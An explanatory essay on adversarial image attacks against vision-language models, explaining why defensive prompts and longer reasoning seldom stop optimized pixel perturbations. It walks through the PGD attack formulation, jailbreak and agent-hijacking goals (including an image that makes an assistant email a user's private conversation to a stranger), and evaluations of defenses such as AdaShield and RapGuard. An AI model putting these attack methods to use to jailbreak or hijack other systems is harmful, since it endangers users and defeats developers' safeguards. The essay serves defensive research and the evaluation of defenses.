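# Why prompt and reasoning-level defenses rarely stop attacks on pixels or embeddings

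## How images enter a language model and how attacks on them are computed

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can give it a photograph, chart or screenshot with a written question, and it answers in text. Assistants that browse the web or operate a computer rely on this ability because images make up much of what is on a screen.

A language model that accepts images also inherits an old weakness of computer vision. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberately computed changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a neural network misread it. They call such an image an adversarial example. In a vision-language model, the result can be much worse than a wrong label, because the model produces open-ended text and sometimes takes actions. Many proposed defenses nonetheless work on the text, either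 by adding a warning to the prompt or by having the model reason for longer before it answers. Whether these defenses can protect the model from an altered image depends on what happens to the image before it reaches the language model.

### From pixels to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of the later robustness research. It has an image encoder (which turns an image into vectors), a small connecting network and an ordinary language model. The encoder comes from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with their captions.

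Preprocessing pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers. The encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches of 588 numbers each. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder's attention layers let each vector draw on all the others, so a change in one corner of the image can alter the vector for the opposite corner.

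The connecting network, or projector, then converts each of the 576 vectors to the length that the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter version (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The converted vectors are called visual tokens. The model also splits the user's question into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a vector of the same length, for each. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the complete input as the 576 visual tokens followed by the word embeddings. The same layers then process both.

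Newer models still use LLaVA's design. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues attached a 50-million-parameter projector to a language model of 743 billion parameters, left the language model unchanged, and fed it the projected patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Models with this design differ mostly in how many image tokens they pass to the language model. InternVL3.5 merges neighboring patches and passes on 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT cuts a large picture into as many as five views and can pass on 2,880 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

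A visual token need not match the embedding of any word. The vocabulary is a fixed list of points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a visual token can be any point in that space that the encoder and projector can produce. Some researchers skip the image and optimize the vectors directly. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) call these soft tokens, meaning arbitrary embedding vectors that correspond to no real word. Soft tokens give an attacker more freedom than an image does, because an image's vectors must be the encoder's output for some valid picture. But hosted services do not normally give users the access needed to write vectors directly into a model.

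### Choosing words and choosing pixels

An attacker who writes text has to pick tokens from the vocabulary, which can make gradients less useful for finding an attack. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each input number would change the output. But a token's embedding no longer matches any token once it is moved slightly, so the attacker has to switch to a different token. That token's embedding is usually far away, where the gradient may be a poor guide.

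Gradients also help in attacks on text, but less than in attacks on images. The method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to shortlist promising replacements for the token at each position. It then draws a random batch of candidates from the shortlists, runs the model on each one to measure its actual effect, and keeps the best. Each round changes only one token, and the next round repeats the process.

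Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so strictly speaking they are discrete too. But the steps are so small that attackers treat the values as continuous and round at the end, as *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) did. The whole path from pixels to output probabilities is also differentiable, and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) exploited this by implementing the path as one function. A single backward pass through that function shows how the output changes with each of the 338,688 pixel values, and the attacker can adjust all of them at once.

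There are also far more possible images than texts of the same token length. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares a 224×224-pixel image that takes up 32 tokens, which has about 10^362,507 possible settings, with a 32-token text drawn from a 10,000-word dictionary, which has 10^128. This difference in size does not fully explain the attacker's advantage with images, since nobody could search even 10^128 texts by trial. The attacker also benefits from having a gradient, which gives a direction in which to change the pixels, and a very large number of pixel values to change.

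### The attack as an optimization

Let x be the original image, q the prompt, and y the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image that solves

maximize log p(y | x + δ, q), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the target text, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change. Even with at most 17 options per value, a 336 × 336 pixel image has up to 10^416,738 permitted versions, nearly all of which look like the original.

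The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x + δ, q) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x + δ, q).

The attacker can compute this without having the model generate any text, by feeding in the target text y and reading off the probability the model assigned to the next token at each position. The target y doesn't have to be the complete answer. Carlini and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful reply, because a model that has begun one tends to continue.

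The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it for image classifiers. One step goes

x_new = clip( x_old + α · sign(∇ log p(y | x_old, q)) ).

The model runs forward on the current image and gives the target text's log probability. A backward pass then gives the slope of that log probability with respect to each pixel value (the ∇ in the formula). The attacker uses only the sign of each slope, raising the pixel value by a fixed amount α if the slope is positive and lowering it by α if the slope is negative. Clipping then returns any value outside the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, or outside the range that a legal image allows, to the nearest limit. In the earlier example, with a red value of 120 and α set to two brightness levels, a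 slope that stays positive moves the value to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the slope becomes negative, the value starts to fall. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps, and Carlini and colleagues ran at most 500.

The attack can ignore the size of each slope and use only its sign because every pixel value has its own budget of ε, and using all of one value's budget leaves the others unchanged. If gᵢ is the slope for value i, moving every value by ε in its favorable direction raises the objective by roughly ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|. This sum can be large even when each term is tiny, because it has 338,688 terms. The estimate holds only near the current image, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes each time, whereas an older method takes a single step of size ε.

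Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence, from small image classifiers, supports using PGD as a default attack, but it doesn't guarantee that an image is safe when PGD fails on it.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only needs the model's answer to be wrong. Here y is the correct answer, and the attacker makes it as improbable as possible. The computation is the same, but with the sign of the step reversed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) formulates this attack for vision-language models.

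An attack can also be computed without the language model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) compute the encoder's vectors for a second picture and adjust the first picture until its vectors are close to those. The gradient passes only through the encoder, which holds between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters in the four models they used. This calculation involves no prompt, so a defensive prompt cannot interfere with it. The prompt can act only later, when the language model is already receiving vectors close to those of the second picture.

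### Goals and access

An attacker may want the model to give a wrong answer, produce a chosen text, comply with a request it would otherwise refuse (a jailbreak), or, when it runs as an agent, take actions the attacker chooses. Bailey and colleagues illustrate agent hijacking with an assistant that reads web pages and can send email. An image on a page makes the assistant write a command that forwards the user's private conversation to a stranger. In the optimization, these goals differ mainly in the text y. To make one image work whatever the user asks, the attacker sums the objective over many different prompts.

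Attack goals vary a good deal in difficulty, which matters when interpreting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. When the goal was to produce a chosen text, Bailey and colleagues counted only an exact match as a success, whereas any wrong description counts in an untargeted attack.

The attacker's goal also affects the budget, ε. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party. A user who wants to jailbreak an assistant controls the whole image and has no reason to hide the changes, so ε can be as large as the pixel range. A third party needs someone else to open the image and wants it to look innocent, or may control only a patch of it, such as one advertisement in a screenshot.

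Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) defines black-box access as being able to send inputs and see only the text that comes back. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on a stand-in model whose weights are public, then tries it on the real target. Success varies widely when the target is a closed model.

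Papers use these labels inconsistently. Many count transfer attacks as black-box. Malik and colleagues apply "black-box" to an attacker who has the weights and gradients but does not know what the user does to the image before it reaches the model. Most readers would call this white-box, since the attacker has access to the model and lacks only knowledge of the defense.

### Readable text, optimized noise and defenses made of words

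An image can also carry an instruction in ordinary letters, like a caption or a note held up to the camera. The attacker doesn't need a gradient, because the model reads the letters and may obey them. A warning in the prompt can identify this kind of attack because the instruction is visible text. If the developer tells the model to describe only the parts of the picture that are not text, the model can in principle find the text and leave it out.

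An optimized perturbation gives the warning nothing specific to refer to, because it forms no phrase or object and is spread across the whole image. One condition that Zaremba and colleagues list for safe behavior under attack is that a model can separate its context into components, so that it can tell data from instructions. In their arithmetic experiments, they put the attacker's text between a pair of tags and instructed the model to ignore everything between them. No such tags separate the image x from the perturbation δ in x + δ. The language model receives 576 vectors, each of which may already mix the picture and the attack. It might still learn to discount the attack, which is roughly the aim of adversarial training (training on attacked images), but an instruction alone does not teach it how.

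*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) defines a security specification as any rule that tells a model to resist the attacker's contribution to its input. The rule may be explicit or learned in training, as when a classifier learns to ignore small perturbations. One experiment attacks a model with an image that contains both readable text and a perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, that pushes the model toward repeating the text. The prompt tells the model that it is a cautious image analyst who will not be influenced by text in the image.

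A prompt-level defense adds instructions to be careful or to ignore suspicious content. A reasoning-level defense has the model reason for longer, or reason about safety in particular, before it answers. Both add text to the context but leave the visual tokens as they are. The model therefore still attends to the vectors that the attack altered as it writes each word of its reasoning.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows exactly how the defense works and optimizes the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts after the defense is completely specified and may start again if the defender changes anything. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes such attacks as the de facto standard for judging defenses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) places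 very little value on any other kind of test.

An attacker can easily adapt to a prompt-level defense. If s is the defensive instruction, the attacker replaces p(y | x + δ, q) with p(y | x + δ, s, q) and runs PGD as before. The instruction is now a fixed part of the function, so the gradient takes it into account when showing how to change the pixels. Reasoning is harder to include because the model writes a different chain of thought each time, and the target text has to come at the end of it. In their soft-token attack, Zaremba and colleagues sampled chains of thought from the model and optimized for the sampled reasoning followed by the answer they wanted.

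## Why a defensive prompt does not constrain an optimized image

When the attacker includes the defensive instruction s in the objective, p(y | x + δ, s, q), the instruction is a constant, much like the model's weights. It changes the function being optimized but not the constraint |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can still submit any image that was allowed before the developer added the instruction.

The attacker also has the advantage of choosing second. A developer chooses one instruction for all users and images, and the attacker then chooses 338,688 pixel values to defeat that instruction. The defense works only if the instruction keeps the target text improbable for every permitted δ, but a test on a set of ready-made images checks only a few of them.

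This argument doesn't prove that a prompt must fail, since some wording might, in principle, make the target improbable for every image in the permitted range. It shows only that the attacker can still choose any of those images. Experiments are needed to measure how much harder a prompt makes the attack. A small calculation illustrates the sizes involved.

### A toy example

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer "yes" where it would normally answer "no". Log-odds are a convenient measure of progress. If p is the probability of "yes", the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 when the two answers are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the log-odds respond to each of them in a straight line:

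log-odds = b + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ.

Here b is the value for the unaltered image and gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. Let the slopes have an average size of 0.001. Moving one pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 then changes the log-odds by about 0.00003, which is nothing. But the attacker moves every value in its favorable direction, and the effects add up:

338,688 × 8/255 × 0.001 ≈ 10.6.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, about half the changes help the attacker, the other half hurt, and they nearly cancel. The remaining effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, and that square root is about 582. With slopes of equal size, the typical effect is 582 × 8/255 × 0.001, or about 0.02. The optimized image changes every pixel by the same amount as the noisy one but moves the model's output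 hundreds of times further. A model can therefore handle a grainy photograph well and still fail on an optimized one.

Now suppose the developer adds a prompt that lowers b by 5, which cuts the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 150. If b was −4, the prompt reduces the rate at which the model answers "yes" to the unaltered image from 1.8 percent to about once in 8,000 tries. But the attacker can offset those 5 units with 47 percent of the budget, or just under four of the eight permitted brightness steps. With the whole budget, the attacker gets a "yes" 99.9 percent of the time without the prompt and 84 percent of the time with it.

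With the same numbers, a test on old attack images can mislead. Suppose an attacker optimized an image without the defensive prompt and stopped as soon as "yes" became slightly more likely than "no", with log-odds just above 0. If a tester then adds the prompt, the log-odds drop to about −5 and the model answers "yes" less than 1 percent of the time. The tester records a success for the defense, although the attacker had more than half the budget left and only needed to continue optimizing the image.

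The prompt matters more when the attacker's perturbation budget is smaller. At a budget of 3/255, the aligned change contributes only about 4 units, so a prompt that contributes 5 in the other direction outweighs it. That could help against a third party who must keep the change extremely faint, but not against a user jailbreaking an assistant with their own image, who has no such limit. Smaller slopes have a similar effect. If they averaged 0.0001, the full 8/255 would contribute about 1 unit, too little to overcome the prompt. Adversarial training tends to reduce the model's sensitivity in this way, which is one reason to expect the same prompt to help some models and not others.

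### What the linear model leaves out

The slope of 0.001 is illustrative, not measured. In a real network, the slopes change as the image changes, so the estimate for the whole budget may be too high or too low. Some pixel values are already near black or full brightness and can move freely in only one direction. A target of many words is also harder to reach than a single "yes" because each word has to be likely in turn.

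A more serious omission is that the toy example treats the prompt as a shift in b and leaves the slopes unchanged. The words and the visual tokens pass through the same layers, so changing the words also changes the slopes. This could help the defender. If a model ignored its visual tokens, its slopes would be zero and no image could attack it, but it couldn't use the picture either. A useful prompt would have to make the model less sensitive to the attack while keeping it sensitive to the picture, and both reach the language model through the same vectors.

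An attack image optimized for one prompt may lose some of its effect under another, even one that has nothing to do with safety, because the gradients change with the prompt. Testing a defense only on old images can therefore make the attack look weaker than it is. An attacker who recomputes the image for the new prompt recovers this loss too.

### Prompts built for text and pictures a person can read

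The best-known prompt-level defenses address a different threat from optimized images. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to stop "structure-based" attacks, in which the image contains harmful content that a person can also see, such as typed words. It puts a safeguard prompt P before the user's question Q. In the notation of *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the model receives the unchanged image v with the text P ⊕ Q, where ⊕ joins the two texts.

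AdaShield has a static and an adaptive version. The static version uses one handwritten prompt that tells the model to examine the image and the question step by step, refuse if either is unsafe, and otherwise answer normally. In the adaptive version, a second language model, the defender, improves this prompt using a small set of malicious examples. Wang and colleagues show one round of this on the project page. The defender writes a prompt, the target model still gives a harmful reply, and the defender uses both to write a better prompt with rules for that scenario. Repeating this produces a pool of prompts, from which the system chooses the best match for each new input by similarity. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), the system can also skip the shield if the input isn't similar enough to any of the malicious examples, which avoids needless refusals.

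"Adaptive" here refers to how the defense chooses its prompt, not to adaptive attacks. This choice complicates the claim that the prompt is constant, since changing the image could change which prompt the system selects. But the pool is finite, so an attacker who knows it can find out which prompt the system selects, run PGD with that prompt in place, and check periodically that the selection has not changed. If the similarity measure takes the image into account, the attacker can also try to push the input's similarity score below the threshold so that the system adds no shield prompt.

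Jiang, Tan and Yue (2024), in *RapGuard*, argue that a general warning misses dangers that arise only when image and text are combined. One of their examples is a picture of alcoholic drinks with a request to teach a child to buy one. RapGuard has the model write its own warning for each case:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The model reads the image, the question and its own answer, and judges whether the answer is safe. If it is, the user receives it.
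3. If not, the model writes a safety rationale, a short analysis of what could be harmful about this image together with this question.
4. The system turns the rationale into a defensive prompt, puts it in front of the question, and asks the model again.

This gives an attacker more to do than a single fixed prompt does, because the model must either approve the harmful answer in its own check or produce it again under the tailored warning. But the model reads the same image at all four steps, so an image that misleads it in step 1 may also mislead it when it judges the answer or writes the rationale. An attacker can also add target outputs for those steps to the objective.

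These prompts work very well on the attacks they were built for. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested AdaShield on six models with MM-SafetyBench, a collection of malicious image-question pairs. The static prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 22.2 percent to 3.5 percent, and the adaptive version reduced it to 2 percent. The static prompt was sometimes more effective. On LLaVA-1.6, it reduced the rate from 34.5 percent to 0.5 percent, while the adaptive version reduced it only to 2.9 percent.

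Jiang and colleagues used the same collection but counted harmless replies instead, as judged by GPT-4 and human checkers. When the malicious keyword appeared in the image as text, the undefended model replied harmlessly 51.4 percent of the time. AdaShield raised that to 89.1 percent and RapGuard to 98.0 percent. When the image came from a picture generator prompted with the keyword and contained no text, the undefended model already replied harmlessly 85.3 percent of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

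They also tested RapGuard on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 pairs in which the written question makes the malicious intent explicit. The images in both collections were made before anyone added a defense. The scores therefore measure how well a prompt stops existing attacks, not how well it would stop an attacker who recomputes the pixels with AdaShield or RapGuard in place. Jiang and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks in their review of the field, as a separate class from structure-based ones.

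A prompt can name what the model should look for when an attack is readable. Wang and colleagues compared AdaShield with an earlier prompt from FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions into images as text. The FigStep prompt tells the model to first check whether the image contains text, and to refuse to help if the text is a harmful instruction.

Prompt defenses also don't require the developer to retrain the model or have access to its weights, and the developer can change the wording in minutes if a new kind of attack appears. They can also have little effect on ordinary use. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, LLaVA-7B scored 33.2 both with and without RapGuard, whose first check lets harmless answers through unchanged. It scored 36.0 with AdaShield. *SHIELD*, by Ren, Dras and Naseem, adds a classifier that sorts requests by type of harm and then blocks them, reframes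 them or forwards them with a tailored safety prompt. The paper reports lower jailbreak rates on five benchmarks. Developers also put safety prompts into web-browsing agents, although those agents have more components to attack.

Readable attacks need no gradients, so they are probably more common in practice than optimized ones, and a prompt that stops most of them is worth having. But a 2 percent attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench does not measure security against an attacker who can optimize an image.

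### Warnings against noise that was computed without them

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that changing the prompt helps against optimized noise, but they tested this with a single run of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger procedure. They attacked each image several times, each time pushing the model's output away from a different correct caption. They set aside the images on which the model had already failed and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision.

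The model's task was to write a short caption. The researchers put one of four things in front of the usual request:

- a statement that the image could be adversarially perturbed
- a statement that the image is adversarially perturbed
- a string of random characters
- an irrelevant sentence about clouds over an ancient city

The random characters and the irrelevant sentence are controls. If they help as much as a warning does, the warning helps because it changes the prompt the attack was optimized for, not because of its meaning.

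At a budget of 8/255, the changed prompts brought only marginal gains for LLaVA with its standard image encoder, though there was plenty of room for improvement. On an established measure of how closely captions match human-written ones, this model averages 100.3 on clean images, 5.1 under the single attack and 1.1 under the stronger one. Based on the toy example, a prompt should look better against the weaker attack, because an image that has only just crossed the line is easy to push back.

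The defense achieved little even though the attacker did not know about it. The attacker had the model's weights but optimized the image for the ordinary request, not the changed prompt. Malik and colleagues add that an attacker who knew the modified prompts could compute images to get around them, so the small gains they measured would probably shrink against an informed attacker.

The task helps explain why a correct warning helped so little. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong caption counted as a success. A model warned that its image is perturbed still has to describe what the picture shows, and the warning contains no information about that. In the readable attacks, by contrast, a refusal counts as a success for the defense, and the model can refuse without recovering the original content.

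The same prompt changes gave larger gains in models that Malik and colleagues had built on adversarially trained encoders. Those models already scored 41.6 and 43.5 under the stronger attack before the prompt changes. Again, the attacker was unaware of the changes, so the test does not show how much of the extra gain would remain if the attacker optimized against the new wording.

### A rule inside the attacker's loop

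McDonald and colleagues tested this argument in their experiment with the cautious image analyst, where the defensive rule was in the prompt while PGD optimized the image. The picture shows baseball players. The text written across it is an insult and a refusal to answer any further, which the attacker wants the model to repeat. One version of the prompt only asks for a description, and the other adds the security specification.

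The researchers compared three models from the LLaVA family:

- LLaVA-1.5 has had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA-1.5 has an image encoder that its developers fine-tuned on attacked images with a budget of 2/255.
- Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 saw attacked images with a budget of 8/255 throughout the training of its encoder and again during instruction tuning.

The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, a correct description of the players that ignores the written text, and the attacker's text had to come next. This detail matters a great deal because the model could obey the rule by stopping there or by giving the attacker's text a low probability.

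The measure of robustness is the attacker's loss, which falls as the target text becomes more probable. A higher loss means the attacker is further from the goal. The table gives the average of two runs after 100 and 300 PGD steps, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Model | Rule in prompt | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 6.4 (1.4) | 2.0 (2.6) |
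| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 2.9 (0.8) | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | No | 7.5 (0.4) | 7.0 (0.5) |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 9.3 (1.1) | 7.2 (0.3) |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | No | 13.5 (0.0) | 12.4 (0.0) |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 21.2 (0.0) | 21.1 (0.0) |

On the standard LLaVA-1.5, the rule did not protect the model and seems to have made the attack easier. After 100 steps the loss was less than half of what it was without the rule, and by step 300 the model was producing the attacker's text. It is less certain that the rule helped the attack than that it failed to stop it, because one of the two attacks without the rule also nearly succeeded. Those two runs had an average final loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so one must have ended near 0.2 and the other near 3.8.

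The result for FARE-LLaVA-1.5 is similar to the toy example. At step 100, the rule had raised the attacker's loss by 1.8. By step 300, the difference was 0.2, smaller than the variation between runs. The rule slowed the attack, but with more steps PGD reached about the same loss as it did without the rule.

On Delta2-LLaVA-1.5, the rule raised the loss by 7.7 at step 100 and by 8.7 at step 300. The attacker made almost no progress between those steps and did not offset the rule's effect. This is consistent with the argument about constants, which doesn't limit how much an instruction can change the function. McDonald and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model's ability, gained from adversarial training, to keep following instructions when its input is under attack.

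The experiment used only one picture, one target text and two runs per condition. McDonald and colleagues also note that they mostly tested smaller models, so the experiment does not show how a much larger model would respond. The contrast between LLaVA-1.5 and Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking in between is less certain.

In further experiments from the same study, the rule helped Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 less. When the researchers did not begin the answer for the model, adding the rule had little effect on any of the three models, including the most robust one. When they began the answer with as many random tokens as there had been in the correct description, the rule raised Delta2's loss at step 300 only from 11.3 to 12.3. FARE-LLaVA-1.5 gained more from the rule with random tokens (from 7.4 to 9.2) than with the correct description. This is hard to explain and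 may be noise, given a standard deviation of 1.6 without the rule. The attack succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 by step 300 whenever the rule was present, whichever beginning the researchers supplied.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that the correct description mattered because, once it is written, the model has satisfied both the request and the rule. The model then has a strong tendency to stop, which the attacker's text has to compete with. Random tokens don't complete an answer, so the model is no more likely to stop after them with the rule than without it.

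The rule therefore helped substantially only when the model had been heavily adversarially trained and its answer already contained a correct description of the picture. In ordinary use, nobody can supply that description, because it is what the user is asking for. The model has to write it from visual tokens that the attack has already altered.

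## Why longer reasoning does not repair a corrupted image

A reasoning model writes working notes in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, because the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Longer reasoning does not repair an altered image, because whenever the model re-examines the image, it attends to the same visual tokens that the attack changed.

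### What the notes are made from

Let v be the visual tokens, q the question, r a chain of thought and a the answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of thought the model might write:

p(a | v, q) = Σᵣ p(r | v, q) · p(a | r, v, q).

*From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning in vision-language models, describes the process in a similar form, with each step depending on the input and the previous step. The visual tokens v appear in both factors, so an attack on them changes both the notes the model is likely to write and how it answers given those notes. Malik and colleagues found that the harmful signal is already in the visual features before they reach the language model, even when the attacker optimizes through both networks.

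Reasoning adds no new information about the picture, since the model computes everything it writes from v, q and some random draws. If the attack has removed all evidence of the right object, longer reasoning cannot recover it. In less extreme cases, the visual tokens may still contain some evidence of a bird alongside stronger evidence of a swimmer, and careful reasoning could then, in principle, identify the bird.

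Looking at an image repeatedly strengthens whichever reading the visual tokens already favor. Suppose a model looks at a picture five times, independently, and takes the majority verdict. If each look is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If an attack cuts the accuracy of each look to 30 percent, the majority is right only 16 percent of the time. Each step in a chain of thought builds on the last instead of voting independently, which makes an early misreading harder to escape.

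Reasoning is more likely to help with ordinary distortions such as blur. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a model to reason explicitly about how an image is degraded and to work around the damage. Blur weakens the evidence for the right answer, but nobody has chosen it to favor a particular wrong answer, so the model may still be right more often than not each time it looks at the image.

McDonald and colleagues showed InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model, an attacked photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The model mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning, stated that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer. It checked the right feature, but the check relied on visual tokens that the attack had altered.

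### Swapping the notes

One experiment separates the damage an attacked image does through the model's written reasoning from the damage it does to the answer directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reasons in words, with white-box access and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They then gave the model the clean image with the reasoning it had written about the attacked one, and the attacked image with the reasoning it had written about the clean one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on samples of 100 to 150 questions from each of three visual benchmarks.

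| Benchmark | Clean image, clean reasoning | Clean image, attacked reasoning | Attacked image, attacked reasoning | Attacked image, clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 42.0 | 25.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 |
| MMVP | 72.7 | 31.3 | 9.3 | 40.0 |
| MMStar | 56.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 52.0 |

When the model was given a clean image and notes from the attacked one, its accuracy on MMVP and MMStar fell by more than half. It often followed the incorrect notes, which shows that a written misreading can mislead the model even when the image is intact.

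Giving the model notes written from the clean image, alongside the attacked image, recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on MMStar, but only about half on V* and MMVP. On those two benchmarks, the altered visual tokens still caused many wrong answers even after the model had read the accurate notes. A defender couldn't use this repair because writing the notes requires the clean image, which the defender doesn't have.

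Long reasoning can also weaken a model's use of the image when there is no attacker. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found that models that reasoned for longer could fail to recognize things in otherwise basic visual questions, which they call visual forgetting. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also cites earlier findings that long chains of thought can shift a model's attention from the image to the text. Under attack, this shift could reduce the direct influence of the altered tokens, but the model would then rely more on text it wrote from those tokens.

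### Where more reasoning does help

The strongest case for reasoning as a defense comes from attacks on text. In a January 2025 study, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks. The attacks included prompts filled with examples of the wrong behavior, instructions planted in web pages, and a program that revised its attack up to 25 times after failures. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

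Human attackers also had a harder time when o1-preview reasoned longer. Forty of them tried to make it break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning did little when the attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. It helped against soft tokens in nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could use enough of them still often succeeded.

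Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its context into parts, such as data and instructions.
2. Safety specifications exist that define what is allowed and how to settle conflicts.
3. The model knows those specifications.
4. It can apply them to the case in front of it, including cases unlike its training data.

They found that reasoning helps with the fourth, but they did not study the other three. In one chain of thought they printed, the attacker's text gives 42 as the answer to a multiplication problem. The model notes that the text is between tags it was told to ignore, and multiplies 66 by 53 to get 3,498. The model could read the rule, the tags and the problem correctly, so it only had to combine them.

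A perturbed photograph fails the first condition because no tags mark off the perturbation. The fourth condition is also harder to meet. A rule such as "name the object and disregard the noise" is easy to understand, but to apply it the model has to tell the object from the noise. In the weevil example, the model would have needed to know that the snout was missing because of the attack.

### The test on images made for other models

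Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images. Their main test of pixel attacks used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255. Other researchers had computed the perturbations on stand-in models to mislead Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The prompt gave o1-v the possible labels, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack. Unlike the text experiments, the image experiments used special prompting.

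McDonald and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from about 46 percent to 39 percent as o1-v reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more reasoning "consistently improves model robustness" on these images, but McDonald and colleagues see the rate leveling off well above the desired zero.

Both descriptions fit the numbers. The improvement is real but small, since seven points on 200 photographs is only 14 photographs. In the text experiments, by contrast, many attacks stopped working almost completely. But zero is too strict a target here, because any wrong label counts and o1-v mislabels some photographs even without the perturbations. Its accuracy on the clean versions is a fairer target, and o1-v still fell far short of it. More reasoning also raised that clean accuracy, so part of the seven points may come from better classification in general.

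The more important limitation is that nobody had optimized these images against o1-v. Zaremba and colleagues state this and name gradient-based attacks on image inputs as a subject for future research. The attacker behind the remaining 39 percent had never seen the model, its reasoning or its prompt, and could not try again, so that figure does not measure how o1-v would fare against images computed for it.

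McDonald and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models that had not been adversarially trained. Each model classified the Attack-Bard photographs either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
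| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |

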